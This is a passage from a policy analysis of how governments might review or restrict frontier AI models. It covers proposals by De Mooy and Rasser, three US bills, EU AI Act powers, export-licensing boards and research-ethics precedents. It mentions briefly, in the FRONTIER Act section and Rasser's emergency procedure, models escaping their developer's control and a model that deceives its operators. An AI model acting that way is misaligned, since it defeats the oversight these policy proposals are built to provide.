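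The Center for American Progress argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, and the think tank infers that Commerce's action helped cause OpenAI's decision. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI also has a Defense Department contract, which gave it other reasons to cooperate. The White House has since become more directive. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

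### De Mooy's five questions

The day after the White House briefing, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposed a way to judge a framework that the public could not read. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that it is reasonable for a government to review powerful models before release. She argues that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer these questions about the process:

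- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public be told, and when?

Based on what has leaked, the August framework's 30-day limit answers only part of the second question. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June, nobody outside knew when the period had started or what would justify extending it.

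De Mooy thinks the rules can be public even if the tests are secret. For decades, US export controls on encryption have used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The kinds of capability that trigger an AI review could likewise be published. She would use the computing power used in training only as a first screen, because developers can make a model much more capable after training without crossing the compute threshold.

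Her most important proposal is to release a model by default when the review period expires. Before then, the government would choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. It would have to give written reasons for its choice. To keep a model off the market after the deadline, it would have to identify the law that allowed this and explain the basis for using it. Developers could appeal to another government authority.

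Officials could then no longer block a model by failing to decide. However, an understaffed agency might miss the deadline on a dangerous model. That mistake is partly reversible for a hosted model, because the government can still restrict it later, but it is irreversible for an open-weight model. A longer review for open-weight models would be a sensible exception.

De Mooy's requirement that officials name a legal power may protect developers less than it seems to. In June the government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but Rasser explains that it is unsettled whether the act covers a foreigner who uses a model running on American servers, since the software never leaves the country. If officials can meet the requirement by citing any statute that could arguably apply, they will usually find one.

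Her default would also do nothing about a model that its own developer withholds. She asks for published criteria for choosing recipients, but the right of appeal she describes is for developers. A bank or foreign cybersecurity agency that failed to get access would know the criteria but would still need somewhere to complain.

### Rasser's agency

Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent AI security review agency, with CAISI as its technical core, and to pass a law written for acting on the agency's findings. In June, the government lacked both a credible body to evaluate security claims and such a law. With only the evaluator, officials would still turn to export controls, and with only the law, they could act on claims that nobody had checked.

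The agency would routinely review each frontier model in the 30 days before release. It would have outside experts validate the results and would write down its findings. Rasser expects most of this work to run alongside developers' existing tests, so it would not necessarily delay a launch by a month. The agency would also accredit third-party evaluators, check developers' plans for fixing problems, and produce both public and classified risk assessments.

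Emergencies would follow a faster procedure:

1. Someone reports a credible and acute threat, such as a new jailbreak.
2. The agency has 72 hours to test that specific claim, using what it already knows about the model from the pre-release review.
3. If the claim holds up, the agency can issue a temporary order that is proportionate to the danger.
4. Independent experts check the finding, and the agency must publish or file a written determination within 30 days.
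5. If the agency misses a deadline, the order lapses.

The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and the courts could review the outcome. The remedy would depend on the risk and could range from a patch to an emergency order.

Developers spend months probing their own models, but Rasser argues that three days could be enough for the emergency team because it would check one reported exploit rather than evaluate the whole model. The June case partly supports him. Amazon's report concerned a particular technique, and the most useful check was to try the same tasks on other models, which a prepared team could plausibly have done in a weekend. A vaguer warning, such as one that a model sometimes deceives its operators, would be much harder to settle in three days.

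Anthropic's models would have stayed online during the 72-hour review, and if the agency had agreed with Anthropic, the likely remedy would have been a patch and some monitoring. The later 30-day deadline would not have shortened the June shutdown, which ended after 18 days.

To protect the agency from capture and politicisation, Rasser proposes:

- fixed and staggered terms for its leaders
- unclassified findings in every case
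- rules on conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for staff moving to or from industry
- several competing evaluators
- funding from Congress instead of fees from developers
- audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress
- an expiry date, after which Congress would have to reauthorise the agency.

Competition among evaluators is the least convincing of these safeguards, because evaluators that compete for developers' business may compete to be lenient. This safeguard would work better if the agency assigned evaluators to cases. The expiry date is useful because an agency that had come to favour the developers or the White House would have to defend its record to be renewed. But developers could also use the renewal to lobby for a weaker agency.

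The design mostly improves how the government makes access decisions. The same agency would investigate a threat, issue the order and write the determination, so independent review would have to come from the courts and the outside experts who validate the agency's findings. The agency's powers also apply only to models that someone wants to release. A company that limited a model to itself and eleven partners would not have to submit it for the agency's review before general availability, unless Congress counted a limited release as a release.

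Rasser also hopes allied governments would accept the agency's findings instead of repeating its reviews, starting with the ten governments in CAISI's international network. They would gain some insight into the American models they already depend on. But a written finding would reassure them only if the new law also restrained orders that exclude users by nationality, as the one in June did.

### Three bills in Congress

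As of early December, Congress has not passed any of the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ mainly in whether a developer may release a model unless the government objects or must wait for its approval.

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let developers release models by default. The July version would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute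 to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on preliminary evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only on a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to withdraw it once the developer met those conditions or the danger passed. The developer could demand a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Customers who lost access would get no hearing of their own.

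The largest developers would also have to hire a private, licensed verification organisation that could access unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. METR has no comparable way to obtain a binding order if it finds something worrying at Anthropic.

This standard does not count help that attackers could already get elsewhere, so the June order would have been hard to defend under it if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a government could perhaps avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. The Center for American Progress's proposal would close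 this gap by requiring disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses, and perhaps by letting Congress override the restriction.

Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, it remains the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

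Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, takes the opposite approach and would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime and, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. Licensing gives the public the most protection against a developer that underestimates a danger. But it would also let the government block a release by delaying its decision, so developers would need a firm deadline at least as much as a right to appeal.

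The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process for developers but are still taking advice on the wording. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The resident evaluators could learn why a company was withholding a model, and unlike METR they would have a legal right to be there. The emergency power would not help someone who thinks a company should release a model it is withholding.

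### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act already covers some of this. It gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if a model may pose a systemic risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

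The Commission can then require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments there, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The AI Act allows any of these measures where "necessary and appropriate", a much looser test than the FRONTIER Act's requirement of an imminent catastrophe. A developer that refuses access or ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

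The developer's rights come partly from an older EU regulation on product safety. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the developer how to challenge it, and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also take the Commission to the EU's courts. Lutnick's letter of June 12 would have been too vague to meet the EU requirement to state exact grounds.

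The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on August 2, 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers do not include a general review of access decisions. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the Act, but refusing to supply a model is not in itself a breach. A European cybersecurity agency that wanted Mythos Preview in April could not have used the Act to get it.

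### The reviewer as gatekeeper

Many opponents of a public reviewer accept that some models are dangerous but object that an official who can hold up a product worth billions can ask for almost anything in return for approval. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this argument in May, when the White House was considering a review of models before release. An administration might begin by asking a developer to show that its model will not help to build cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The developer earns nothing from the model until the reviewer decides, so it has a strong reason to give way, and the public may never learn what it conceded.

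Loesel's main example is China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. He writes that a light requirement became a licensing system as regulators withheld approval until models conformed to "core socialist values". American courts and newspapers would make this harder to repeat in the United States, and Chinese regulators never had much independence, but his point about incentives does not depend on the comparison. The Center for American Progress, which is on the other side of American politics, also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, or give one party's national committee early access before an election.

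A gatekeeper can also unintentionally favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, can wait longer for a decision, and employ people who already know the officials. A Just Security article suggests that the leading developers may welcome the arrangement, because government approval makes them look responsible while smaller rivals struggle to obtain it. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies early and try to become trusted partners. That is good advice for clients, but it shows how a list without criteria favours companies with connections.

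Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Publishing the rules would address the secrecy but would not satisfy someone who objects to licensing itself. Loesel would keep testing at CAISI voluntary, with developers sharing models that have materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to prepare for new threats without letting it hold up a release as leverage.

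Rasser responds as he does to fears of capture, arguing that whatever the risk in a statutory agency, it is "strictly less" than under the informal system that produced the June order. Commerce's letter weakens the case for Loesel's alternative in particular, because CAISI's voluntary agreements were already in place and did nothing to prevent it. Voluntary testing limits what CAISI can demand, but not what the rest of the government can do with its existing powers.

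Still, "strictly less" is an overstatement. The June order affected one company, made headlines around the world and collapsed within three weeks. A mandatory review would apply to every frontier model, so a small abuse could recur at each launch without anyone outside noticing. Written findings help only if the bargaining is done in writing. Fixed terms protect an agency's leaders from a president but do not stop those leaders from using their own leverage over a developer.

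Deadlines probably offer better protection against extraction, because an official who cannot delay a release indefinitely has much less to sell. De Mooy's default addresses this directly, and Rasser's lapsing orders and burden of proof also reduce officials' leverage. The FRONTIER Act gives officials the least leverage, since they must make a specific finding before they can stop anything, and a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act gives them the most. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its heaviest routine duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so those duties would fall on incumbents rather than their smaller rivals.

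## Boards modelled on export licensing

Deadlines limit how long one official can hold up a model. Another protection is to make that official share the decision with departments that have different priorities. The United States has long done this with export licences, which companies need before sending certain products with both civilian and military uses to certain foreign buyers. In June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not need approval from any of the boards that settle licensing disputes.

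### How an application moves up

An exporter applies for a license to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The timetable for reviewing applications comes from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995). Congress wrote it into law in 2018, and BIS's *Part 750* contains the current rules.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days after registering an export licence application to check it and either decide it or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department makes no recommendation within the 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

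When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, and a department that dislikes the result can take it higher:

| Level | Who decides | Time to appeal to this level | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | No appeal needed | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days | 11 days |
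| Export Administration Review Board | Heads of departments, by majority vote | 5 days | 11 days |
| President | The President | 5 days | No limit |

Together with the first 39 days, these limits add up to 90 days, the deadline for BIS to resolve the application or refer it to the President. Some delays don't count, including checks on the foreign buyer, consultations with other governments and any pause the applicant agrees to.

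Commerce chairs all three committees. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part without a vote. Only departments can appeal from one level to the next, and the head of the department must sign any appeal to the Review Board or the President. An applicant can present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but no such opportunity appears in the rules for the higher levels.

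If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to deny a licence, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal under BIS's *Part 756*. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, who can refuse a hearing and need only decide within "a reasonable time". The original decision normally stays in force during the appeal.

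### The case for copying it

The committees make departments argue with each other in writing. When two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, outsiders did not learn why the offices wanted particular customers excluded. Under a procedure like this one, an office that opposed a customer would have had 30 days to give reasons and a legal basis, or lose its say in the decision. The departments also have different concerns. Defense looks mainly at military risks, while State deals with the allies who lose access. The executive order also requires the Review Board to consider the domestic economy as well as national security.

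Officials can use secret evidence without showing it to a private auditor. BIS reviews any available intelligence about the parties to a sale, and the CIA attends the committees' meetings. This would matter if the government restricted a model because it knew a foreign intelligence service was trying to use it.

BIS can also grant an export licence with conditions. If it intends to deny one, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and name an official who can discuss them. A company missing from the annex to Lutnick's June 26 letter received neither a conditional approval nor a notice of this kind.

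The membership can change to suit a new technology. When President Clinton moved many encryption products into this system in 1996, he gave the Justice Department a vote on them through Executive Order 13026. A president could similarly add a department with expertise in how hospitals and power companies depend on software.

### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy's example of a public threshold with classified methods also comes from encryption, where the limit on key length was published. Export controls on chips use a public threshold too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other listed places more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a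 standard measure of chip capacity. A supplier can check whether the computing power exceeds this threshold without seeing the intelligence that led officials to choose it.

Such a number is harder to find for a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some closed models. The controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to King & Spalding. But training compute measures what went into a model, and as De Mooy points out, more efficient algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, which suggests that the exact figure is a poor measure of danger.

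A threshold based on capability would be closer to the real concern. For example, the government could announce that it will review any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts, but keep the network's design secret. In the British test described earlier, Mythos Preview would have met that threshold with three successes, while GPT-5.5 would have fallen short with two. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so a usable threshold would need many more runs.

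The length of an encryption key is easy to verify, but a developer might find that its model cannot complete a simulated attack that government testers say it can. If the test were classified, the developer could not tell who was right. A board that used secret tests would therefore need someone outside the testing agency to inspect them and judge whether they measured what the public threshold described.

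### The system's record

In fiscal 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled 37,943 licence applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2%, according to Marine Link. It approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and presumably returned most of the rest without a decision. In 2025 it processed only about 30,500, and the average time rose to 62 days. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes that average as well within the 90-day limit and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews.

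However, that average covers only the applications BIS finished, so one that has been waiting for a year does not raise it. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington think tank in early 2026, 56% of the exporters who answered reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The sample was 31 companies, mostly large semiconductor firms that trade associations had contacted, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Still, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) also found applications pending for one to two years. A July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reports that the bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely, and linked the delays to Commerce's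 loss of about 20% of its staff.

The 38-day average in 2023 shows that applications can move quickly under the same rules, and CSIS regards the problems as mainly administrative. But the rules do allow such delays. Other departments lose their chance to object if they miss their deadlines, but an applicant does not automatically get a licence if BIS misses the 90-day limit. Several companies told CSIS that their applications for China seemed to be waiting at the last stage for guidance from BIS's leaders. Some companies hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to find out where their applications stood. The committees can do little about these delays, because they step in when departments disagree, not when one has yet to decide.

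The committees have not kept decisions stable from one administration to the next either. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences involving companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, while its successor granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. BIS was trying to make its predecessors look careless, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the shorter period. The same departments had votes, so the change probably came from senior officials.

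### Who has no seat

Every voting member works in the executive branch under the President, who also hears the final appeal. This is a reasonable way to settle arguments inside a government but a poor way to find out whether the government as a whole is wrong, especially if the White House wanted the restriction.

The applicant may never see the most important evidence, because officials can leave it out of the denial notice on national security grounds. Outsiders see even less. Since 2025 BIS has had to give Congress an annual list of certain applications, with the names of the companies, the value of the sale and the outcome, but the law exempts the list from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). A company that suspects BIS of favouring its rivals cannot use the list to check.

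No committee member represents the people who would use the product. In a dispute over an AI model, these might include hospitals, maintainers of open-source software and the cybersecurity agencies of allied countries. Part 756 allows an appeal by "any person directly and adversely affected" by an action of BIS, so a customer that lost access to a model could try to appeal. But the head of BIS, an Under Secretary, would have to reverse the bureau's own decision or, in the case of the June order, overrule the Secretary. Executive Order 12981 creates no rights that a customer could enforce in court.

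### Why the June order bypassed the boards

Executive Order 12981 covers licence applications. Lutnick's letter of June 12 instead announced that Anthropic now needed a licence. No other department had to agree to this requirement, and the committees would have had a case to review only if Anthropic had applied. An application must identify who will receive the technology, and Anthropic could not even tell which of its users were foreign.

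Commerce eased the restriction in the same way. In the June 26 letter, as quoted by Reddie, it wrote that "a license will no longer be required" for the organisations in the letter's annex and their foreign employees. Commerce thus chose more than 100 recipients without granting any licences, and the duties to give reasons and meet deadlines never applied.

Under the executive order, any department head can require the Secretary of Commerce to refer an export licensing matter to the Review Board, but the board only makes recommendations on these referrals. It is debatable whether "licensing matter" includes a decision to require a licence.

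The same gap also caused trouble in the opposite direction. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported that President Trump had approved action three times since May against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Their sources said Commerce failed to carry it out each time, and that by November the heads of the Treasury, Defense and State Departments were pressing for it. Commerce denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Ten days after the third approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new chip rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

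Commerce restricted Anthropic's models within a day in June, but according to the sources it resisted several senior officials over the chip curbs from May to November. Both cases concerned what the rules should be, which the licensing committees do not decide. A board for AI models would have the same weakness unless it had power over the original order as well as any exceptions to it.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

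Commerce's earlier opinions add to Rasser's doubt about whether export law covers a hosted model. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In several other opinions, BIS found no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

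The government's best reply relies on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national, the law can treat this as an export even when both are in the United States. A model that writes working exploit code for a foreign user arguably passes on such knowledge. But this argument would support a filter on dangerous requests more easily than an order covering every foreign national and every use, since most of what people ask Claude has nothing to do with controlled technology.

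The November rule restricts the supply of American chips to data centres abroad that serve companies from listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this a "logical extension" of controls on shipping chips to those companies. The rule does not cover a foreigner using a model on a server in Virginia. It also deleted the entry for AI model weights from the export control list. BIS had never enforced that entry, but removing it five months after the June order makes Commerce's policy on models harder to determine.

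If a review board took its powers from export law, a court could decide that most hosted models were outside its jurisdiction. The board would also have no say when the government kept a model from Americans, as when it kept many of them waiting for GPT-5.6. So Congress would need to pass a separate statute that let the board review any government restriction on a model, whichever law officials cited.

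### An adapted board

Such a board could keep the export licensing committees' written reasons, votes and access to secret evidence, but change most other features. It might have seven voting members: one each from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Homeland Security, and three outsiders with security clearances and fixed terms. One outsider would chair the board, and a restriction would need at least one outsider's vote to stand. Two outsiders should know how to test models, and the third should know the organisations that depend on the models. CAISI and the intelligence agencies would supply evidence but not vote, as the CIA does on the present committees.

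The developer or any member department could bring a case, and the State Department could bring cases for allied governments. Organisations that lost access or failed to get it could also apply if they showed that they maintained important systems. The board would need to turn away most individual complaints, because Anthropic's tiers of access alone could produce more refusals than seven people could read. It could instead take a few cases that raised the same issue, such as whether foreign hospitals should qualify.

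Ninety days is too long when a model is already offline. The board could adopt Rasser's 72 hours to test the original claim, give departments five more days to make written recommendations, and vote by the tenth day. If it failed to vote, the restriction on a hosted model would lapse, so no department could prolong it by delaying. The clock would stop only if the developer failed to hand over evidence. On this timetable, the board would have ruled on the June order by June 22, eight days before Commerce lifted it. Disputes over who gets early access are less urgent and could take 30 days.

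The board could uphold a restriction until a stated date, narrow it to certain capabilities or users, replace it with conditions such as closer logging, or cancel it. If officials had refused an applicant, the board could make them reconsider and give reasons. Each ruling would have a public version, and a president who overruled the board would have to do so in writing.

The board would be much less useful when a developer withholds its own model. Export licensing begins when a company wants to supply something, and Anthropic did not want to supply Mythos Preview to the public in April. The board could still hear an excluded organisation, ask Anthropic for its evidence and publish a recommendation, but departments that buy from Anthropic and sometimes quarrel with it would be poorly placed to judge whether its caution was justified.

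## Boards modelled on research-ethics review

Only government employees vote on export licences, but the boards that review medical and behavioural research on people must include at least one member from outside the institution doing the research. A hospital gains money and prestige from a drug trial, so it may misjudge the danger to patients, much as a developer may misjudge the danger of its own model. In 1974 Congress required institutions applying for federal health-research grants to set up an institutional review board (IRB). Congress acted after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades after penicillin became the standard treatment.

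### How an IRB decides

An IRB has at least five members with varied backgrounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at least one must be mainly a scientist, one mainly a non-scientist, and one unconnected with the institution, even through close family. One person can fill the last two roles, so a board may have only one lay outsider. Members with a conflicting interest can answer questions about a study but cannot help review it.

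Before enrolling anyone, the researcher sends the board a written plan of the study, called a protocol. Kutz (2009) lists the main conditions for approval in *Human Subjects Research*, testimony to Congress. The study must minimise risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Participants must give informed consent, and the researcher must protect their privacy. Boards have no formula for weighing risk against benefit. A board might accept a toxic drug for patients with a fatal cancer and reject the same drug for headaches.

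The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse. It must review a riskier study at a meeting attended by a majority of members, including a non-scientist, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The board must review such a study again at least once a year while it continues. One experienced member can clear certain low-risk studies alone.

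### Judging applicants as well as projects

Data access committees make decisions more like Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners. Genetic records can reveal a person's risk of disease, and sometimes their identity without a name, so research archives release the most sensitive records only to people who apply. Typically, an applicant describes the project, lists the people who will handle the data and promises not to try to identify anyone. A senior official at the applicant's institution also signs the application, which makes the institution answerable for misuse.

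The committee checks that the project fits what the original participants agreed to, because some participants consent only to research on a particular disease. It also checks that the applicant is a qualified researcher whose institution can keep the data secure, and it can reject a good project if the applicant fails this check. Approval usually covers one project for a limited time, and the committee can cut off a user who breaks the terms.

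An AI developer could copy most of this to decide who gets access to a model's hacking capabilities. But the organisation that holds the data usually appoints the committee, so the arrangement is closer to Anthropic's own vetting than to independent review.

### The H5N1 papers

The closest precedent for withholding a frontier model is a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. More than half of the few people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus did not spread from person to person, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and submitted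 their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. This panel of experts had no legal power over either journal. In December it recommended publishing the general findings without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board's conclusion that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication".

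The plan resembled a limited release, in which everyone would get the conclusions and only people with a legitimate need would get the methods. It failed partly because nobody could get the methods to those people. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". A developer can avoid this problem by giving selected users access to a hosted model without handing over the model.

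Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. This time it also considered unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

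NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers would not immediately help an attacker, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds, pigs and people, and that other countries might cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic if the United States appeared to be hiding health information.

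The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and seemed as lethal as the original strain, so his paper could soon help someone do harm. They doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data in the near term, and worried that officials would watch for the laboratory mutations and miss more important natural ones. The members had read the same paper and questioned its author, yet they disagreed about what his virus could do. An AI review board could be just as divided over a model's hacking skills. The NSABB did publish its vote and the arguments on both sides, whereas the public learned far less about the June order.

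### Complaints about the review

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, wrote to NIH that its officials had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre he directs, reported on his leaked letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He complained that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also complained that nobody from frontline H5N1 control had spoken and that the security briefing was almost useless.

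NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge, as reported in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that members had received the draft agenda a week earlier and Osterholm had not commented on it. She also wrote that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and WHO had represented surveillance work, and that many members had called the briefing thorough. She answered most of the details of the charge, but NIH had still paid for the experiments and organised the meeting to review them. A developer that picked the witnesses for a review of its own restriction would have the same conflict of interest.

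Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, argues in *H5N1* (2014) that the review came far too late and that officials should have examined the experiments for security risks before they began. Once the papers were nearly ready to publish, secrecy made the dispute worse, because board members had sworn confidentiality and could not correct leaks or false reports. The Dutch government complicated the dispute further by invoking export-control law.

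Ehrlich proposed replacing the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, could call its own meetings and could see security information. Any agency that had funded the research would have only a limited part in the discussion. Research institutions and journals could also ask the commission for advice. She left open whether its guidance should bind the agencies and who would hear appeals.

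### The rules since 2012

The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice in April 2012, as The Scientist reported, and both papers appeared that year. By then the government had issued a policy requiring agencies to screen the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2013 the health department added seven conditions for funding certain H5N1 experiments and moved the final review to a level above the funding agency. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that the altered virus could arise through natural evolution, because this prevents scientists from creating a pandemic threat that would otherwise be very unlikely to exist.

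After several laboratory accidents, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014 and wrote new review rules in 2017. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) noted that September that they had missed the deadline.

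The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026. In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread, and could seriously harm society. Research that might meet the definition goes through two reviews:

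1. A committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five life-science experts, works with the researcher to assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks.
2. A single national review body recommends to the funding agency whether the work can go ahead. It should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

The agencies had until October 18 to establish the national body. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised none of these concerns. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

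The policy meets several of Ehrlich's demands, including review before the work starts. But the national body still only makes recommendations, and the policy merely encourages institutions to put local people on their committees. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

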